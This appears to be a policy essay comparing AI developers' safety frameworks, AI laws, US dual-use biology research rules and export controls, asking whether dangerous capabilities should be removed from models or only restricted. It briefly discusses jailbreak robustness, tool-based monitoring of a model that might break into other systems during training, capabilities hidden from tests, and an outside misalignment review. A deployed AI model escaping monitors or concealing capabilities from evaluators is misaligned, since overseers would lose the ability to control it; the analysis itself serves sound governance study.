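Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19.

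At the first threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security for the weights. At the second, it promises protections at least as strong, covering a wider range of uses. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. For the second threshold, it recommends safeguards that even a well-staffed group would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. It also suggests security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, the level designed to stop most hacking by leading states. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

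Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Either removing the capability or combining a good classifier with good security would meet that standard. The policy has no threshold for hacking, even though Anthropic has detailed restrictions on using its public models for hacking.

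OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each subject:

| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws automatically | Secure the weights, and add safeguards against misuse before release |
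| Critical | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, roughly match the distinction between harm that adds up and harm that needs only one success. High mainly covers attackers doing more of what they already do. Critical includes the possibility that one person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. For both, OpenAI prescribes safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

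Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, also starts from capability levels at which a model would be dangerous without further safeguards. Under the company's September 2025 definitions, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The definition for hacking is similar but covers high-impact cyberattacks. Google DeepMind says in *The Frontier Safety Framework* that it aims to ensure "severe risks are mitigated" when a model reaches such a level. The April update raised the security required for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

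Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It builds on a 2025 framework that listed specific catastrophes, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, or helping unskilled people make known weapons. In that earlier framework, Meta committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these catastrophes if it couldn't reduce the risk, and to withhold a model that would significantly help towards one until it had reduced the risk. Withholding a model was an important safeguard for Meta because it had published the weights of many earlier models.

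Publishing a model's weights can turn these flexible standards into something close to a duty to remove the capability. Anthropic's policy has no clause on publishing weights. But if anyone could download a model that had crossed the policy's first threshold, Anthropic could hardly argue that its classifiers would prevent misuse. It would have to keep the model's capability below the threshold to publish the weights and still meet the standard. OpenAI treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Before releasing gpt-oss, it checked that the model stayed below the High threshold even after training meant to make it dangerous.

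A developer also has an incentive to remove a capability from a hosted model, since a model below the threshold doesn't need the safeguards required above it. This incentive works as intended only if the tests detect capabilities that a developer has hidden rather than removed. OpenAI says its tests aim to measure "the full extent of model capabilities".

### The first model to cross a Critical threshold

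On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for hacking capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company moved Astra's training and testing into more isolated computer systems and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

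OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It did so partly because of a separate security incident involving Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said it would release the model with stronger safeguards. The model's system card is dated 3 September.

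The threshold led OpenAI to delay valuable work. But less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the system card, and OpenAI kept the capability in the weights. Its framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are adequate.

Many of the new measures also addressed the danger that a model might break into other systems during training, which restrictions on customer use can't address. Removing the model's hacking skills would also have reduced that danger, but OpenAI would have lost a capability it wanted to give defenders, and perhaps some of the model's programming skill.

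A company can also withhold a whole model. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met a different threshold, for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause keeps both dangerous and useful capabilities from the public, but the company can end it at any time.

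### Severity, irreversibility and competitors

The companies reserve their thresholds for extreme harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no general figure but refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Most individual cases of fraud and routine hacking would not reach these levels, so companies deal with them mainly through their ordinary usage rules.

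OpenAI applies thresholds to a capability only if the harm would be immediate or people would have no feasible way to remedy it. This criterion concerns whether people can repair the damage, but a developer choosing between removal and restriction also needs to know whether it can take back the model. For example, a company can withdraw a hosted model after someone uses it to start an epidemic, but it can't undo the epidemic.

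Both companies use a fixed baseline to define some of their thresholds. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for its new weapons threshold is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. This avoids a baseline that rises with every release.

However, both companies consider competitors' actions when setting safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI's own conditions require it to confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

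Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy also promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

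Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all its competitors have strong protections and that its own are weaker. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it. Anthropic must also publish how it made the comparison, though it can leave out sensitive details.

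Clauses like these make restrictions more attractive than removal. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the developer can loosen a classifier within days but would have to retrain a filtered model. If the rival's weights are public, a developer that relaxes its safeguards in response may never have a reason to restore them.

Another of Anthropic's promises could encourage removal. If a competitor adopts a measure that reduces the main risks significantly better, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match it. Suppose another company filtered virology out of a leading model and showed that the knowledge was hard to restore and that the model remained nearly as useful to customers. Anthropic would then have to try to match that result, though it wouldn't have to delay its own models while it tried.

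### Which laws are binding

Company frameworks are voluntary unless a law makes them enforceable. The table shows how much each law, agreement or proposal leaves to the developer.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who judges whether the safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | The developer first, then the European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | The developer first, then the European Commission |
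| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer, though the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer, with outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | The developer, though a federal regulator could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | A federal regulator, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A federal regulator, with evaluators inside companies |

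The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can show that it complies either by following the code of practice described earlier or by other means. Meta, for example, declined to sign the code in 2025.

The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which must include measurable tiers and a margin for error. Filtering the training data is one of several measures a company might use.

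The code also exempts a model from its security rules if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But as open models improve, developers could stop protecting increasingly dangerous weights without any regulator having decided that the overall risk was acceptable.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage,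 a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. Because its main duties depend on the amount of computation used in training, the law could miss a dangerous model that a developer trained very efficiently.

A company must explain in its framework how it reduces catastrophic risks and secures unreleased model weights, but the law lets it choose the methods. It can comply by promising only classifiers, without removing any capability from the model, but if it promises to filter its training data, the state can enforce that promise.

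The law may not make a company's most ambitious promises enforceable either. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules, and said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A court might therefore hold a company to its legal document but not to everything in its better-known safety policy.

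The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could check whether a company keeps its commitments, which is different from telling it which capabilities to remove.

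According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

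A regulator with the power to block releases could require removal in particular cases without a general rule. It could stop a company from publishing a model's weights until the company had removed a certain capability, and still accept classifiers for the hosted version. The federal government showed in June that it can stop a release without a new law, when it used export controls against Fable 5.

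AI companies are also trying to influence the legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of development. None of these requires removing particular capabilities. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft bill that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

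### Whether a rule should name the method

The best argument for not specifying a method is that a rule could easily require the wrong one. If a law in 2024 had required unlearning, companies could have complied with techniques that mostly hide a capability rather than remove it. Companies might have met a filtering requirement with Anthropic's experimental filter, which left two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. A requirement to filter out hacking material might also have made models worse at programming without making them much safer.

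Companies have found their own detailed rules hard to keep up to date. Anthropic used to list specific protections for future models but now considers that approach "overly rigid". It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, according to its changelog. Legislators could hardly revise a law that often. A single required method would also be unlikely to suit both hosted and open-weight models.

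Critics object that a company can call a weak restriction sufficient. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The analysis of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Restrictions usually cost less than training a new model, so developers have a financial reason to judge them adequate.

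Anthropic concedes part of this objection. It says companies may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and that outside bodies should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. In October 2026, METR's outside review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Although the review wasn't about misuse, a company could just as easily reach a reasonable conclusion about its classifiers on weak evidence.

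A regulator could avoid both problems by specifying what evidence companies must provide instead of which method they must use. Companies that relied on restrictions would have to show how often determined attackers got past them and how many serious attempts they expected, while those that relied on removal would have to report the resources needed to restore the capability. For open weights, the regulator would ignore any safeguard that users could switch off or train away.

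None of the company frameworks or binding laws described here sets a maximum success rate for attackers or a minimum cost for recovering a removed capability. Choosing those figures would be hardest for biology, because nobody knows how often a successful answer would lead to an outbreak. A regulator could still require companies to publish their measurements before it sets limits, starting with open-weight models, where it has the strongest reason to demand proof of removal.

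## What dual-use research policy teaches about withholding knowledge

Governments faced a similar choice about dangerous biology experiments long before AI models could help with them. They can stop an experiment so that the knowledge never exists, which is like leaving a capability out of a model's weights. They can also let it go ahead and limit who sees the results, for example by withholding the method from the published paper. This is more like restricting a model's use, because someone still has the details and has to decide who may see them.

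### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice published an experiment in which they added a gene from the mouse immune system to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist mousepox and many that had been vaccinated against it. Readers could reasonably wonder whether a similar change to smallpox would make the smallpox vaccine less effective.

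The case was one of several that a committee of the US National Research Council considered under the geneticist Gerald Fink. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, the committee named seven types of experiment that experts should review before anyone carries them out. These are experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
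- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

Each item describes a result, not a subject. A laboratory wouldn't need special review to study how influenza spreads unless its experiments were likely to make the virus spread better. The committee wanted research institutions' existing biosafety committees to review the listed experiments first and refer hard cases to a national body, but it didn't propose banning any of them. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also recommended a national advisory board, which the US government soon created as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

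### The ferret experiments

The board's hardest case came in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams with US funding wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. They tested this in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam put three mutations into an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. The virus could then travel through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages, and as few as five mutations seemed to be enough for this. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin gave the 2009 pandemic flu virus the protein that H5N1 uses to attach to cells. With four mutations in that protein, the hybrid also spread through the air, though it killed none of the ferrets.

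Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's sent its paper to *Nature*. In December 2011, the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board thought misuse could be catastrophic, and it asked the government to find a way to give the full details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which lasted about a year.

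The plan depended on a way to share the missing details, and officials couldn't find a workable one. Under long-standing policy, the US government either classified basic research or left it unrestricted. It had no existing system for sending the missing parts of an unclassified paper to scientists in many countries, and export and freedom-of-information laws made one harder to design. Someone would also have had to choose the recipients and trust them not to leak the details. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than publishing partial versions quickly.

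The board examined revised papers in March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revised version of Fouchier's paper made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air hadn't died, and the board no longer thought that either paper would immediately enable misuse. It had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds. Members worried that countries would stop sharing virus samples if others withheld what they learned from those samples. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the meeting had been weighted towards publication. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

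Redaction was difficult partly because a journal gives every reader the same text, so the board needed a separate channel for the people who should have the details. A hosted AI model can provide that channel, because its developer can check identities and answer different users differently. But even the redacted papers would have told a skilled virologist that the virus could become airborne in mammals. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts. Both viruses also existed before the board made its decision, so it could influence only how many people knew how to make them.

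### From review to prohibition

The US government published its first general policy on dual-use research in the same week as the board's reversal. It required funding agencies to review projects that combined any of 15 agents and toxins with any of seven types of experiment. The government issued further policies in 2014 and 2017, and in May 2024 it combined its rules into a single policy with two categories. Each category had three tests, covering the agent, the type of experiment and the expected outcome.

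Category 1 covered work with listed agents and toxins if scientists could reasonably expect the work to have one of nine effects, such as making a pathogen more harmful or resistant to treatment. The work also had to be likely to yield knowledge or products that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. Making anthrax resistant to an antibiotic would be an example.

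Category 2 was narrower and covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It applied to experiments that scientists could expect to make such a pathogen spread more easily among people, cause more severe disease or evade immunity. It also applied if they planned to recreate or use an extinct or already enhanced one. In either case, the result also had to be a possible threat to public health or national security. The ferret experiments would be an obvious candidate for this category.

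The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than a year after the order.

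| Rules | Agents covered | Results that trigger the rules | Consequence | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report (2004), a proposal | Microbes and toxins | Seven | Review before the work starts | Local committees, then a national body |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Listed agents and toxins | Nine | Allowed with an approved safety plan | The institution and the funding agency |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Four | Allowed only after a further federal review | Also the department above the agency |
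| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Seven | No federal funding | An independent body, if the project might qualify |

The seven results in the 2026 policy are close to the Fink committee's list, with additions such as recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The Fink committee wanted experts to review such work, but the government now refuses to fund any that could seriously harm society.

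If a project might produce one of these results, a new independent body must review it and be satisfied that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency. It can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers have declared that the rules don't apply. If an experiment unexpectedly produces one of these results, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they and their institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

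The government planned to implement the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review process.

### Too broad and too narrow

The American Society for Microbiology objected in a public statement that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. The projects already on hold partly support the complaint about breadth. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended 40 in 2025, and about half involved tuberculosis,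 which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies and didn't use a pathogen directly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage research on infectious disease in general. She points out that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict its result. The mousepox team, for instance, wasn't trying to defeat a vaccine.

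*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules identified dangerous work using a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones focus on the possible consequences of the research. Judging consequences can cover an agent that nobody thought to list, but a list is easier to apply, since two reviewers may disagree about the consequences of the same experiment.

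The policy is also narrow, because it can withhold only federal money. A company that takes none can still do the prohibited experiments. The government "strongly encourages" such companies to follow equivalent rules and says that stopping all of this research would require new legislation.

### Restricting data instead of experiments

Some researchers want to apply controls to the data that experiments produce, before AI developers can train on it. More than 100 scientists supported the general idea at a meeting held for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had drawn up early safety principles for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five biosecurity data levels:

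| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes, proteins and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
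| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to secure computers that hold the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Anyone who trained a model on the most hazardous data would have to leave the model's weights on those computers. Hospitals and health agencies already use similar systems for patient records, although not for training large AI models.

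The proposal covers only new data, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* puts the restricted share at about 1%. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers currently have to guess which data is risky because no experts have given them guidance (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). She wants legitimate researchers to have the data, but not through anonymous downloads that nobody can trace or recall.

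Restricting data could make removal last longer. Maiwald and colleagues cheaply reversed the filtering of protein models largely because the missing sequences were public. If attackers couldn't get the data, they would have to repeat the laboratory work that produced it to recover the capability. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting data would make it safer to publish models with open weights. But controls on new data can't do much about viral sequences already online, so they would mainly protect new measurements of what particular mutations do, which are expensive to produce.

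The levels are also based on the assumption that a model needs those measurements to learn the most dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. If larger models can predict transmissibility this way, level 1 data would be more dangerous than its position suggests, and the framework would need revision.

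Another objection is that restrictions could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a 2026 post from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were measuring how its spike protein attached to human cells, and vaccine makers were using such results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4.

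Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. But in January 2020, a panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. A policy could instead lift the restrictions automatically when a new human virus appears and let the panel restore them later. That would be faster, but the panel couldn't recall anything scientists had published in the meantime.

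### Why Evo 2 and ESM3 left out viruses

Without official guidance, the developers of two well-known open-weight biological models decided for themselves what to withhold. One of them, Evo 2, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. Its developers included viruses that infect bacteria but left out those that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues write in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they wanted to make sure a model anyone could download didn't spread the ability to manipulate and design human viruses.

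The developers had worked with outside experts who raised concerns about misuse after the first Evo's release. They then checked whether the exclusion worked. Evo 2's predictions showed no correlation with laboratory measurements of how well human viral proteins function, and when testers tried to make it design such proteins, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion, and Black and colleagues later partly confirmed this.

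The developers of ESM3-open removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. They gave more general reasons than those given for Evo 2. They call safety an important part of the model in the model card, and write in Biohub's *ESM3* that such powerful technology requires responsible development. They did not publish the weights of the largest ESM3 model.

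Both teams used boundaries that are easy to check, since a database usually records which organisms a virus infects. But these boundaries also exclude many viruses that pose no threat to people, and material that is useful for vaccines. The data levels would allow a finer distinction, though someone would have to judge what a model could learn from each dataset.

Other developers have reached different conclusions. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses and judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model built specifically for virology, and says technical and safety problems had limited the use of Evo and ESM in that field. Either team may be right about its own model, but the exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3 can't prevent access to a capability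 if another developer publishes a model that has it.

### What carries over to AI models

The H5N1 case is a good reason to decide early. Under the 2026 policy, scientists must assess a project before they apply for funding and keep assessing it during the work. An AI developer could do the same by deciding what to filter before pretraining and checking again after each later stage of training. The developer might fail to foresee the result, as the mousepox team did. But it can first train small models with and without the data, which is much safer than making a small amount of a dangerous virus.

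Biology also shows why the categories need to be narrow. The Fink committee named specific results, and Bloomfield and colleagues name types of data that could teach a model to produce similar results. A developer could filter out "measurements of what makes a human virus more transmissible" instead of "virology". Whoever applies the filter could then tell that most work on tuberculosis or antibodies should stay in. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older research rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated". An AI company that filters whatever seems "potentially hazardous" would invite the same disagreements over what qualifies.

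Who makes the decision also matters. For decades, NIH funded much of US biology and wrote many of its safety rules, then left institutions to apply them. Bloomfield and colleagues think this gave too much authority to people with a stake in the research. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they judge whether their own safeguards are adequate. Deadlines and appeals would also help researchers who apply for trusted access to a model and are refused without a clear reason.

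The comparison is weaker on what a reviewer can inspect. The advisory board could read two papers and identify the sentences that mattered. Nobody can read trillions of letters of DNA that way, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes what AI systems can infer from such data as beyond ordinary review. A model can also combine many findings that reviewers would have approved individually, so approving each document doesn't show that the finished model is safe.

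Research rules also barely constrain most AI developers. A company without federal grants isn't threatened by losing them for five years, which would be a severe penalty for a university laboratory. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. If someone used a model to design a more transmissible virus, the funding ban would apply only when a federally funded laboratory proposed to make the virus.

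Few developers of biological models have filled this gap voluntarily. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of leading language models had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other biological AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want data rules that bind all scientists, whoever funds them. These rules could cover developers that grant conditions don't, because a company that needs restricted data would have to apply for it. But other countries would need to adopt similar rules, since anyone could still get a restricted dataset if a laboratory abroad posted it online.

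## What export controls teach about tiers

Under current US research policy, an experiment mostly either gets federal money or doesn't. Export controls have many more levels between free trade and prohibition, so they are a closer model for a developer that wants to give different users different capabilities. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US system for dual-use products, software and technical information under the Export Administration Regulations.

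### How the US sorts a product

A fermenter is a tank for growing microbes. A company can use one to make vaccines, and a hostile government can use one to make weapons. Anyone who wants to export one from the United States starts with its technical details. The government's control list includes fermenters that hold 20 litres or more, under classification 2B352, but generally not smaller ones.

Each classification comes with a reason for control, which here is mainly the risk of chemical and biological weapons. The exporter then checks a chart to see whether that reason requires a licence for the destination country. A 50-litre fermenter needs a licence to go to Egypt but can normally go to Germany without one, because Germany belongs to a group of countries with similar controls.

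Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on the end use and the end user. Even a ten-litre fermenter needs one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for biological weapons, and the government keeps a list of organisations that face extra restrictions. If a sale needs a licence, it may be covered by a licence exception, a standing permission for certain kinds of sale, such as replacement parts. Otherwise the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

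A classifier that judges only the text of a request is similar to an export control check on technical details. Trusted-access programmes also check the end user and the end use.

### Strong encryption for some customers

Encryption protects bank payments, but it can also hide the messages of criminals and foreign armies. Until 1996, the US government treated most strong encryption as a munition. Software companies therefore made two versions of some products. Web browsers for Americans used 128-bit keys, while those for foreigners used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In January 1997, a graduate student broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

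Some foreign versions of the Netscape browser contained the code for strong encryption but had a setting that turned the encryption off. A free program called Fortify turned it back on. Netscape had restricted the capability without removing it, and anyone with a copy of the browser could undo the restriction.

In 2000, the government relaxed the rules for most commercial products. It now sorts encryption roughly like this:

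| Product | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Shared-key encryption with keys of up to 56 bits | Outside the controls on strong encryption |
| Mass-market products, such as phone apps | Free export to most countries |
| Other ordinary strong encryption | Licence exception, often with a yearly report |
| Sensitive products, such as code-breaking tools | Government review first, then a licence for government customers in many countries |
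| Published source code | Generally outside export control |

Key length is now a small part of the decision about whether to allow an encryption export. A messaging app and a code-breaking tool may rely on the same mathematics, but the government treats them differently because of what they are for and who wants them. Sales to countries under a broad embargo, such as Cuba and North Korea, face stricter rules.

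### Why publication is the last point of decision

Export controls generally don't apply to published software or technical information, meaning material made available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the First Amendment and its protection of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because a licensing officer can't control who gets something that everyone can copy.

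In the 1990s, the US government controlled the export of the encryption program PGP if its source code was on a disk, but not if it was printed in a book. Volunteers took books of the code to Europe, scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 2000, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, although the government can still regulate it for a good enough reason.

The exclusion has exceptions. For example, Commerce controls files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, even if someone has posted them online. A government could try the same with model weights, but it would probably face a free-speech challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

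If a government controls private weights but not published ones, a company needs a licence to send its weights to one laboratory abroad but not to publish them for the whole world. After publication, neither the company nor a licensing officer decides who gets the model, so the company has to remove a dangerous capability before it publishes.

### A control on weights that never took hold

The Biden administration issued a rule of this kind, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The rule is best known for limiting chip exports, but it also created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exclusion for models with public weights, which left most open-source development outside the controls.

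The rule didn't last long enough for anyone to see how well it worked. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Its threshold would have been a poor guide to any particular danger. A common way to estimate the computing used in training is to allow six calculations for each weight and each token. For Evo 2, the open-weight DNA model, whose largest version has 40 billion weights, this gives:

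6 × 40 billion weights × 9.3 trillion letters of DNA ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations

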